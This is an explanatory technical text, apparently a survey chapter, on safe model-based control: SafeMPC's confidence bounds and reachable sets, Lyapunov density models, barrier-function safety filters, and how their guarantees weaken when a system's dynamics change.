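In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) designed SafeMPC to keep a machine safe both within and beyond the planning horizon. Before each action, SafeMPC must find a plan that returns the machine to a region with a known safe controller, even under the worst model error consistent with the data. For example, a car could enter a corner only if it could still slow down and return to the centre of its lane.

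The guarantee covers the whole run. With $\mathcal X$ as the allowed states and $\mathcal U$ as the allowed actions,

$$\Pr\big[x_t \in \mathcal X \text{ and } u_t \in \mathcal U \text{ for all } t\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Unlike a per-step chance constraint, $\delta$ limits the total risk, however long the machine runs.

### What the proof assumes

Koller and colleagues write the dynamics as

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t),$$

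where $h$ is a known prior model and $g$ is its unknown error, which a Gaussian process learns as in the race-car controller. The system itself has no randomness, and the controller knows the current state exactly. Only the measurements that train the model contain noise, and large noise values must be at least as rare as in a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$.

The error $g$ must be one fixed function, which rules out a robot that gains a battery after the recording. It must also have a known limit on its *norm*, $\|g\|_k \le B_g$, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel $k$. For a function built from kernels centred at points $z_i$,

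$$g(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z,z_i), \qquad \|g\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j).$$

The functions with a finite norm form the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. With a squared-exponential kernel, a function with a small norm has small values and changes slowly.

Finally, the designer must supply a backup controller and a *control-invariant set*, here the safe region $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$. Once the state is in this region, the backup controller keeps it there forever while staying within the action limits. The region can be small, and the initial measurements can come from inside it.

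### The confidence bound

Under these assumptions, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every input $z$, every coordinate $j$ and every number of measurements $n$ together:

$$|g_j(z) - \mu_j(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_j(z), \qquad \beta_n = B_g + 4\sigma_w\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the Gaussian process mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements could provide about $g$. The bound has to hold at all inputs simultaneously because the planner searches over them. If it held with high probability only at each input separately, the search could find the few inputs where it fails, which is another form of model exploitation.

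The formula for $\beta_n$ gives too small a value when the noise is low. Suppose that $g$ is zero everywhere, the prior variance is 1, $B_g = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$. After one measurement the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 1.15, but with Gaussian noise the error at the measured input exceeds 1.15 standard deviations about a quarter of the time. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use a version with the correct scaling:

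$$\beta = B_g + \sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\sigma_w^2\big) + 2\ln(2/\delta)},$$

where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between recorded inputs. If the log-determinant is 40, $B_g$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, then $\beta$ is 8.1. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises it only to 8.7, but raising $B_g$ to 10 raises it to 17.1. A high probability of safety therefore costs little, while a cautious guess at the norm costs a lot.

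### From one step to a whole plan

The confidence bound applies to one step from a known state. For later steps, SafeMPC computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state the machine could be in. It uses ellipsoids because they are easy to transform and to check against constraints. An ellipsoid has a centre $p$ and a shape matrix $Q$. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, SafeMPC takes four steps:

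1. Linearise $h$ around the centre and the planned action. The new centre is $h(p,u)+\mu(p,u)$, and the shape becomes $AQA^\top$, where $A$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the state.
2. Add the confidence width $\beta\sigma(p,u)$ in each coordinate.
3. Add a limit on the error from treating $h$ as linear and $g$ as constant across the ellipsoid. If the farthest point is a distance $l$ from the centre, this limit is $\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}l^2 + L_g l$, where $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ changes and $L_g$ limits how fast $g$ changes.
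4. Enclose the box from steps 2 and 3 in an ellipsoid, then enclose the sum of this ellipsoid and the one from step 1 in a new ellipsoid.

For shape matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the last enclosure is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1+1/c)\,Q_1 + (1+c)\,Q_2, \qquad c = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}Q_1/\operatorname{tr}Q_2}.$$

Enclosing the box in an ellipsoid requires care in an implementation. An ellipsoid with the shape matrix $n\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1^2,\dots,b_n^2)$ contains a box with half-widths $b_1,\dots,b_n$, but Koller and colleagues print $\sqrt n\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1,\dots,b_n)$. With two equal half-widths, their ellipsoid contains the box only if the half-widths are at most 0.71, so containment can depend on the choice of units.

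In one dimension, the ellipsoids are intervals and their radii simply add. Take a cart that should move by the commanded distance, so $h(x,u) = x+u$, and let $g$ be its slip. Suppose that the slip changes by at most 0.2 m per metre of position or command, the standard deviation is 2 cm at every planned point, and $\beta$ is 2. Since $h$ is linear, $L_{\nabla h}$ is zero, and the radius grows as

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + 0.2\,r_t + 0.04.$$

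If the starting position is known, the radius is 4 cm after one step, $1.2 \times 4 + 4 = 8.8$ cm after two, and $1.2 \times 8.8 + 4 = 14.6$ cm after three.

Feedback slows the growth. With a feedback gain of −0.5, the plan corrects half of any deviation from the centre, so the first term falls to $0.5\,r_t$. The slip term rises slightly, to $0.224\,r_t$, because the command now varies with the position. The table gives the radius in metres.

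| Steps ahead | $\beta=2$, no feedback | $\beta=2$, feedback | $\beta=8$, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 0.582 |

At $\beta=2$, the radius passes 1 m at the tenth step without feedback but levels off at 0.145 m with it. Koller and colleagues include this kind of feedback in their predictions, so the planner has to check that the corrections stay within the action limits.

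### Why the machine stays safe

SafeMPC accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region, which makes the region a *terminal set*. If the cart's safe region extends 0.5 m either side of the origin, a three-step plan without feedback must end within 0.354 m of the origin when $\beta$ is 2. When $\beta$ is 8, the last interval is too wide to fit, so SafeMPC rejects every such plan.

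The safety proof works by induction:

1. Suppose that the confidence bound holds, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. The real state then lies in every ellipsoid of every plan that the machine follows, and the rest of the argument involves no further probability.
2. The run starts in the safe region, with the backup controller as the stored plan. This plan is safe by assumption.
3. At each step, the planner looks for a new acceptable plan. If it finds one, that plan replaces the stored one. Following it to the end violates no constraint, and the backup controller can then take over.
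4. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the machine continues with the stored one. The planner has already checked the remaining ellipsoids, and the real state is still inside them.
5. In both cases the machine has a safe plan at the next step, so the argument repeats for as long as it runs.

Many MPC proofs rely on a stronger property, *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a planner with an acceptable plan now will find another at the next step. SafeMPC lacks this property. Its old plan ends in the safe region, but a new plan of the same length ends one step later, and there may be no acceptable action for that extra step. Failing to find a new plan is still safe, but it can hurt performance because the machine has to head back to the safe region.

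### Tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole

The 2018 experiments used a simulated pendulum that had to stay near upright. Its motor was too weak to bring it back once it tipped beyond a certain angle. The prior model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from the safe region. The task was to collect the most informative measurements while always being able to return to the safe region.

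With a one-step plan, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe region, and exploration soon yielded little new information. Four-step plans yielded the most information. With five-step plans, the final ellipsoid was so large early on that exploration became too cautious. The ellipsoids shrink as more data is collected, so Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon as learning progresses.

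They also added a *performance trajectory*, a second plan that uses ordinary Gaussian process predictions and is optimized only for the task. Both plans must start with the same action. This improved exploration at every horizon except the one-step horizon.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why the two plans need to be optimised together. A machine stands at 0 on a line and can move by −1, 0 or 1. Position −1 has the best score but is forbidden, and position 1 has the next best. A safety filter that replaces the preferred action, −1, with the nearest safe one, 0, leaves the machine stuck. Planning for score and safety together moves it to 1.

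The 2019 study also tested a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target 0.4 m from the end of its rail. It compared SafeMPC with two-step safety plans to a cautious MPC controller with chance constraints and no backup. Each setting had 48 runs of 50 steps. The table gives the share of runs that failed and the average final-episode cost of the successful runs.

| Performance horizon | Cautious MPC failures | Cautious MPC cost | SafeMPC failures | SafeMPC cost |
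|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | Over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

At the longest horizon, SafeMPC was safer than the cautious controller and did the task almost as well. At the shorter horizons, it stayed safe but did the task badly. The cautious controller failed with a horizon of 5 because it didn't account for later consequences, and with a horizon of 15 because it often found no acceptable plan and had nothing to fall back on. Some of SafeMPC's advantage therefore comes from having a backup rather than from the quality of its ellipsoids.

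These experiments do not test the guarantee itself. Koller and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, and in 2019 they designed the backup controller from a linearisation of the true system, which a real user wouldn't have. The absence of failures in 48 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Where a norm bound could come from

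Scampicchio and colleagues note that $\beta$ is typically chosen heuristically, because the theoretical bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) list SafeMPC among the methods that fix $\beta$ by hand, and point out that the safety guarantee then no longer holds.

The norm is hard to bound from above because measurements give only a lower bound, and the function may vary much more between the measured points. Impacts are especially difficult. If an impact changes a velocity from 1 to −1 between two inputs 0.1 length-scales apart, a function with those values has a norm of at least 20 under a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1. If the inputs are 0.01 length-scales apart, the norm is at least 200, and a true jump has no finite norm. The assumption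 therefore suits a pendulum better than a walking robot whose feet strike the ground.

Fiedler and colleagues reduce the other part of $\beta$. They replace $\gamma_n$, a worst case over all possible datasets, with quantities computed from the recorded data. Their simplest bound is

$$|g(z)-\mu(z)| \le B_g\,\sigma(z) + \sigma_w\big\|(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*\big\|\sqrt{N + 2\sqrt{N\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

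where $\mathbf k_*$ contains the kernel values between $z$ and the $N$ recorded inputs. It requires the recorded inputs to be independent of the measurement noise, which may not be true if the robot was reacting to noisy measurements. Their other bound allows for such reactions. As printed, however, it has the same scaling problem as SafeMPC's formula when the Gaussian process noise variance is below 1. The formula that Prajapat's group uses avoids both problems. All of these bounds still need $B_g$, and Fiedler and colleagues leave a systematic way of deriving it from expert knowledge to future work.

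*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper limit on the true function's norm from data. It generates random functions from the same space and uses their norms to overestimate the true function's norm. The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent samples from one distribution, which is hard to check because there is only one true function. The method searches for good settings without trying unsafe ones, so it does not by itself provide safe multi-step plans.

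Another approach drops the norm and assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the designer has to trust the prior instead of knowing $B_g$. This covers a wider class of functions, because a typical draw has no finite norm. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives error bounds from this assumption and uses them to prove that a tracking controller is safe. *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to several steps and computes every constant from the model. Its intervals contain the Gaussian process's own trajectories with a chosen probability at each step, but they do not account for a mismatch between the process and the real system.

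### Guessed kernel settings

Both approaches need the right kernel, and users normally fit its length-scale to the data. A poor fit can make the bounds much too narrow. In the earlier example with a single observation, doubling the length-scale without changing the data cut the variance at a distance of 1 from 0.64 to 0.23.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the hyperparameters and derives an error bound that allows for this uncertainty. The user does not have to specify limits for the hyperparameters in advance. The bound did better than those from standard and fully Bayesian Gaussian processes on regression benchmarks, and it improved performance in a control problem. The bound applies to common kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. Fiedler and colleagues show that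 their own bounds weaken only gradually when the kernel is wrong in certain ways, but they leave open how to make the guarantee account for fitting the kernel.

### Finding a backup controller

Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable controller and safe region are difficult to find for general systems. For a car, driving slowly in the centre of the lane may be enough. For a walking robot, standing still might work, but a robot in the middle of a fast stride may need several steps to stop, and the ellipsoids grow with each step.

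The 2019 version of SafeMPC relaxes the requirement slightly by letting the machine leave the safe region again under the backup controller, as long as it never violates a constraint. Maiworm and colleagues assume a certain bound on the model's error and need neither a backup controller nor a terminal region. This simplifies the computation, but their proof may cover fewer starting states.

### Tighter sets from sampled functions

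SafeMPC's ellipsoids can be far larger than the real uncertainty, partly because they allow for the worst value of $g$ at every step separately. A patch of floor that makes the cart slip forward will do so on every crossing, but the ellipsoids include a cart that slips forward on one crossing and backward on the next. Another reason is that they use a single limit $L_g$ everywhere. The 2019 study reduces this second effect by also linearising the Gaussian process mean. The remainder then depends on how fast the standard deviation and the slope of the mean change, and the designer can compute both rates from the model. If the mean in the cart example is flat and the standard deviation changes by at most 2 cm per metre, the radius after three steps falls from 0.146 m to 0.125 m.

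Sampling whole functions removes the first effect. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) draws a set of possible dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and looks for one action sequence that satisfies the constraints under all of them. Each function stays the same throughout a simulated run. On a simulated pendulum with a 31-step horizon, the spread of trajectories from 20 sampled functions was close to the spread from 200,000. In the same test, the earlier race-car controller's linearised predictions were much too narrow, and SafeMPC's ellipsoids were much too wide.

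A simulated car using this method overtook other vehicles without violating any constraint. That test used two solver iterations per time step, which took 64 ms on average, slightly more than the car's 60 ms control interval. Planning with one iteration took 32 ms. The method has no closed-loop guarantee, because its 20 samples may not cover the true dynamics.

The 2025 method from Prajapat's group supplies the missing guarantee by calculating how many samples are enough. Let $q$ be a lower limit on the probability that one sampled function is within $\epsilon$ of the true one at every input. All $N$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-q)^N$, so it is enough to choose

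$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

The other half of $\delta$ covers the possibility that the limit $q$ is wrong. If $q$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.001, 73 samples are enough. If $q$ is one in a million, with the same $\delta$, about 7.6 million are needed. A smaller tolerance $\epsilon$ lowers $q$, so it requires more samples.

The planner then adds a margin around each sampled trajectory to cover $\epsilon$ and any bounded noise in the system. This margin grows at each step, but it starts much smaller than the full confidence width. For the cart without feedback, a tolerance of 2 mm grows to 7 mm after three steps, whereas the full confidence width grows to 146 mm. The rest of the reachable set is the spread of the sampled trajectories.

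After each real step, the controller discards any sampled function whose new predictions differ too much from its previous ones. The limits on this difference are wide enough that a function within $\epsilon$ of the truth is always kept. Discarding the others makes the method recursively feasible, meaning that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds because, for each remaining function, the old plan followed by one safe action in the terminal set is an acceptable new plan.

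In a simulated lane change, the team predicted reachable sets 51 steps ahead, using up to 20 million samples for the tightest set. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were extremely large by 14 steps and too large to compute beyond that. For a pendulum, 70 samples were enough for a stated safety probability of 99.9%, but the team used simulation to estimate the chance of drawing a close function, so the 99.9% is not fully proven. The proof still requires a known norm bound and a terminal set. One solver iteration for the pendulum took 105 ms on a powerful graphics card, seven times the 15 ms control interval.

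## Keeping a whole trajectory within the data

SafeMPC and its successors need a terminal set and a bound on the norm of the dynamics function, which a log does not provide. A log does show which states and actions were common, so a simpler rule is to allow only common ones. A *density model* estimates how common each state-action pair is in the log, written $P(s,a)$, and a *density limit* requires $P(s,a) \ge c$ at every planned step, for some threshold $c$. However, an action that satisfies the limit can lead to a state where no action satisfies it.

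### A familiar step into unfamiliar territory

Suppose a robot stands at a junction between a ramp and a corridor. The operator usually stopped recording at the top of the ramp, so the log contains many climbs but little data from after them. The table gives each pair's share of this invented log.

| State | Action | Next state | Share of log | $-\log P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Climb ramp | Top of ramp | 0.40 | 0.92 |
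| Junction | Enter corridor | Corridor | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Top of ramp | Walk on | Ledge | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Ledge | Stand still | Ledge | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Corridor | Walk on | Corridor | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Corridor | Turn back | Junction | 0.04 | 3.22 |

With a limit of 0.1, both actions at the junction are acceptable. If the ramp earns more reward, a controller that checks one step at a time will climb it. At the top, the only available action has a share of 0.05, and the next has a share of 0.01. The corridor is less common in the log than the ramp, but every action along it has a share of at least 0.20.

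### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density of the next step with the lowest density that the machine will have to accept later. The idea comes from *control Lyapunov functions*, which give each state an energy that some action can always keep from rising. With deterministic dynamics $s' = f(s,a)$, a Lyapunov density model is a continuous function $G$ that satisfies two conditions for every state and action:

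$$G(s,a) \ge -\log P(s,a), \qquad G(s,a) \ge \min_{a'} G(s',a').$$

Theorem 5.3 follows directly. If $G(s,a) \le -\log c$, the condition on the left gives $P(s,a) \ge c$. The condition on the right guarantees a next action whose $G$ is no higher, so the same argument applies at every later step. The pairs with $G \le -\log c$ therefore form a control-invariant set inside the familiar region, and the same $G$ defines such a set for every $c$.

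A function that is very large everywhere also satisfies both conditions, but it would block every action. Kang and colleagues use the least restrictive choice:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The maximum picks out the least familiar step of a future, and the minimum chooses the future in which that step is as familiar as possible. To compute $G$, start with $-\log P$ and repeatedly apply the *backup operator*

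$$\mathcal{T}G(s,a) = \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\; \gamma \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Without a discount ($\gamma = 1$), the values can only rise, and they converge to the closed form wherever it is finite. For the robot at the junction, this takes two updates.

| State and action | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, climb ramp | 0.92 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Junction, enter corridor | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
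| Top of ramp, walk on | 3.00 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Ledge, stand still | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Corridor, walk on | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Corridor, turn back | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

The ramp action first takes on the value of walking on from the top, then the value of standing on the ledge. With a limit of 0.1, $G$ can be at most 2.30, so the robot must enter the corridor and keep walking.

A discount below 1 simplifies the theory but weakens the constraint. Kang and colleagues say that it counts distant densities as lower than they are, but it counts distant shares below 1 as higher. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a share of 0.01 ten steps ahead counts as 0.20.

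### Why a longer plan does not fix the density limit

Planning two steps ahead would have kept the robot off the ramp. But for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues can construct a log on which a density limit fails, even if the planner knows the true dynamics and densities.

With a horizon of ten steps, the construction uses a line of whole-number positions. The agent starts at 0, its action is the distance it moves, and its reward equals the action, so it prefers to go right. The log has 22 equal parts, each with a share of $1/22 \approx 0.045$. Ten are single steps right, one from each of positions 0 to 9. Ten are single steps left, one from each of positions 0 to −9, and one is standing still at −10. The last part is spread over, say, 1,000 actions at position 10, each with a share of 0.000045.

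With the limit at $1/22$, ten steps to the right are all familiar, so the agent takes the first. From position 1, it can no longer turn back within the data, because the log contains no steps left from positions 1 to 9. If it keeps going right, a ten-step plan has to include an action at position 10, where no action is familiar. Planning eleven steps ahead would have avoided this problem, but the same problem would occur on a longer line.

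At the start, the Lyapunov density model allows only a step to the left. The agent walks to −10 and stays there, with the share at 0.045 throughout. It loses a point at each step on the way, so in this case staying within the data means giving up the task.

### Training the constraint and using it in a planner

Because the true dynamics and densities are unknown, Kang and colleagues first fit a density model to the log, then train a network for $G$ on the recorded transitions, with the backup as its target. A second network approximates the exact minimum by learning to output the action with the lowest $G$.

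This search for low values can exploit errors in $G$, just as a policy can exploit errors in a dynamics model. Training therefore includes a conservative term, similar in purpose to COMBO's, to raise $G$ for actions missing from the logged data. As printed, the term mostly raises values that are already high. An implementation should instead minimise $\log\sum_a e^{-G(s,a)}$, which mostly raises the lowest values.

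The planner then maximises reward subject to $G(s_t,a_t) \le -\log c$ at every planned step. Even a one-step plan accounts for the long-term future, because $G$ already includes it. If none of the sampled actions satisfies the limit, the controller uses the network's lowest-$G$ action.

Proposition 8.2 bounds the error in the learned function. After many updates, the average error over the log is at most

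$$\frac{R\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average fitting error in any update. Kang and colleagues call $R$ the system's *recoverability* and define it as the largest factor by which density can rise along a path. Their proof, however, needs the largest factor by which it can *fall*. An error at the ledge affects only 1% of the robot's log, so it barely changes $\varepsilon$. But the backup carries the error to the ramp action, which makes up 40% of the log. The factor is therefore at least 40, whereas the printed definition gives 10. With a factor of 40, a discount of 0.9 and a fitting error of 0.01, the bound is 4 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of 55 in density.

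Proposition 8.5 shows that the trajectory's guaranteed density shrinks over time if there is a discount. With a limit of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the guarantee after ten steps is only 0.0014, even if every network is perfect.

### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on three simulated tasks: moving a hopper to a target position, landing a lunar lander on a chosen pad, and choosing insulin doses to keep blood glucose near a target of 140 in SimGlucose, a model of a diabetic patient. Noisy experts produced 8.5 million transitions for the hopper and 1.65 million for the lunar lander, and a standard feedback controller produced 1 million for SimGlucose. They used a discount factor of 0.9 for SimGlucose and no discount for the other two tasks.

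All the controllers planned with a learned dynamics model. One used the Lyapunov constraint, another used a density limit, a third limited the disagreement among five dynamics models, and the last had no limit. The share of runs that ended in failure, such as a fall, was a rough measure of how often the system left the region covered by the data.

The threshold had a large effect. Kang and colleagues expressed it as a percentile of the constraint's values on the logged data, where a higher percentile is stricter. At 0 the hopper fell over, at 50 it hopped to the target, and at 100 it stood still. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ANYmal D when they varied the penalty weight.

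The Lyapunov constraint gave the highest reward on all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and summed over a range of thresholds. Without a limit, the controller rarely succeeded. However, some details of the experiments favoured the Lyapunov constraint. Every controller planned only one step ahead, which is when a density limit is least able to account for later steps. For the hopper and the lander, the team labelled the points where recordings ended early as low density when training $G$, which gave $G$ information about failures that the density limit apparently lacked. As with the penalty weight in *MOPO*, finding the best threshold required runs in the simulator.

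### What staying in the data leaves open

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's predictions aren't guaranteed to be accurate even within the data. Familiar states can also be dangerous, as when the log contains many falls.

The freedom the constraint leaves depends on how the log was collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. The set in which the system could stay at high data density was tiny when the log came from random actions centred on zero, but it covered most of the high-density region when the log came from a noisy stabilising controller.

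The constraint is learned from the same log as the dynamics model, so both can be wrong in the same places. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) averages $G$ over the possible next states, which no longer protects every run. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 1.20 nine times in ten and to one with a value of 4.61 otherwise. The average is 1.54, well below the limit of 2.30, but one run in ten still reaches a state that the data covers poorly.

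Han and colleagues also replace the density of the recorded data with the frequency of each state-action pair in the trained policy's own simulated rollouts. Their policy is a transformer that can adapt its behaviour to example trajectories in its input without retraining. Before acting, it simulates several futures and adds segments that satisfy the Lyapunov condition to its input. They report cutting safety costs and failures by up to half, with returns at least as good. But a pair can be frequent in simulation because the model is wrong, so this measure is less closely tied to the recorded data than the original density.

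### Filters for images and unsafe states

Suh and colleagues add the log-density of each planned step to the reward instead of imposing a limit. Their method learns only the gradient of the log-density, which is easier to estimate in high dimensions than the log-density itself. With 750 recorded transitions, a real robot pushed a box to three goal regions. But the penalty covers only the planned steps, so the planner can still enter a trap just beyond its horizon. Each planning iteration also took one to two seconds.

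Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, built a filter that works from camera images and corrects the actions of any controller. It learns a *barrier function* that is positive on states like those in the log and negative elsewhere. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the function from falling too fast. To get examples of unfamiliar states, the method picks actions that a cloned policy would rarely choose and simulates each for one step.

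In a driving simulation, a car whose controller only drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time in collision with a wall. The filter reduced this to 1.6% and altered the controller's actions much less than the strictest density limit, which reduced it to 8.8%. A limit on ensemble variance hardly helped. Castañeda and colleagues note that training enforces the barrier conditions only at individual data points, so nothing guarantees that the car stays within the data.

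Their log contained only safe driving, so staying close to it was also safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) uses logs that include labelled unsafe states. Training makes the barrier function negative at those states and lowers it at states that randomly sampled actions would reach. The filter therefore avoids both known failures and unfamiliar states.

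UNISafe, from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, returns to the worst point along the future but replaces density with ensemble disagreement. It extends *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), which computes safety values in a compact state learned from images. Apart from a discount, the safety value satisfies

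$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the compact state and $\ell$ is negative in a failure. This is the Lyapunov backup with the signs reversed. UNISafe also makes $\ell$ negative when disagreement exceeds a threshold, which it sets using held-out trajectories.

Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

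| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The UNISafe paper attributes the weaker result for density to density being hard to estimate in a high-dimensional learned state. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The method's statistical guarantee covers how often it flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often the robot fails.

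Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that UNISafe could be too cautious or not cautious enough. In a simulated manipulation task with altered timing and delayed images, it had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept treating the arm's state as unfamiliar. In a driving test, a slippery patch absent from the training data made the car travel 1.5 times as fast, but ensemble disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

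## What the guarantees lose when the environment changes

The slippery patch in the last driving test was in effect a local environment change, because the same command had a different result there than in the data. All the guarantees so far assume that the system's dynamics stay the same between recording and use. Their proofs use this assumption at different points, so a change weakens each guarantee differently.

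### Where each proof fixes the dynamics

| Guarantee | Premise that fixes the environment | What can fail after a change |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's lower bound | The error estimate covers the model's distance from the real dynamics at every state and action | The penalty is too small |
| MOReL's lower bound | The model's error is at most $\alpha$ for every pair labelled known | Known pairs have larger errors |
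| MBPO's return bound | The model error on the log equals the error in the system where the policy will run | The measured error is too low |
| SafeMPC's safety proof | The unknown part of the dynamics is one fixed function, and the backup controller holds the system in the safe region | The ellipsoids miss the real state, or the backup fails |
| Lyapunov density model | The function that gives the next state is the same as in the log | A familiar action leads to a state with no familiar action |

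Yu and colleagues use the same $T$ for the dynamics that produced the log and the dynamics in which the policy will run. If the two differ, an error estimate can be admissible for the logged dynamics but too small for the new ones. Kidambi and colleagues use the data to label state-action pairs as known, so a change in the dynamics can make all the labels wrong at once.

A further weakness of trust regions is that the distance $\varepsilon_\pi$ between the new policy and the behaviour policy stays the same when the environment changes, since it depends only on the policies, not on their effects. A policy that copies the behaviour policy perfectly has $\varepsilon_\pi = 0$, but it will still fail in the new environment if the behaviour policy would fail there. In that case, a tight limit on $\varepsilon_\pi$ keeps the new policy close to one that no longer works.

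SafeMPC's two premises can fail separately. For example, suppose a cart moves by the commanded distance and its safe region extends 0.5 m either side of the origin. From any position $x$ in that region, a backup controller that commands $-1.2x$ takes the cart to $-0.2x$, well inside the region. If a repair changes the gearing so that the cart moves twice the commanded distance, the same controller takes it to $-1.4x$. A cart starting at 0.4 m then ends up at −0.56 m, outside the safe region. In Koller and colleagues' method, the backup controller is used when the planner has run out of acceptable plans, so there is no further safeguard if it fails.

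When the environment changes, a Lyapunov density model still meets the requirement that $G$ be at least $-\log P$, because that depends only on the log. The other condition, that some next action has a $G$ no higher than the current one, may not hold, because it depends on where the current action leads. In the example with the ramp and the corridor, suppose that somebody waxes the corridor floor, and walking on now sends the robot sliding to the ledge. The stored $G$ for entering the corridor is still 1.61, below the limit of 2.30, so the robot enters, walks on and reaches the ledge, where the only action makes up 1% of the log. If $G$ were recomputed for the new dynamics, it would be 4.61 for walking on, the same as on the ledge. The robot could still avoid the ledge by turning back to the junction each time it entered the corridor. But turning back makes up 4% of the log, so $G$ for entering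 the corridor would be 3.22, and the limit would rule out both actions at the junction.

### How much return a change can cost

Let $T_{\text{old}}$ be the dynamics during recording and $T_{\text{new}}$ the dynamics during use. Suppose that the total variation distance between them is at most $D$ at every state and action. By the triangle inequality,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat T, T_{\text{new}}) \le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat T, T_{\text{old}}) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T_{\text{old}}, T_{\text{new}}) \le u + D.$$

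The telescoping lemma holds for any two sets of dynamics, so it can compare the model directly with the new system. For rewards between 0 and 1, the one-step error in value is now at most $(u+D)/(1-\gamma)$. The rest of MOPO's argument is unchanged. If $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ is the penalised return in the model, then

$$\eta_{\text{new}}(\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1} D = \tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{\gamma D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

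The extra loss is the discounted sum of $D$, multiplied by the largest possible value. With a discount of 0.99, this comes to $9{,}900\,D$.

The same reasoning applies to the other return bounds. We can treat the old environment as a model of the new one, so a policy's returns in the two differ by at most this amount. Subtracting this amount from any lower bound on the old return therefore gives a lower bound on the new return. Lobel and Parr's tighter formula also applies, with $D$ as the one-step error.

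| Size of the change, $D$ | Loss by the classical formula | Loss by the tight formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |

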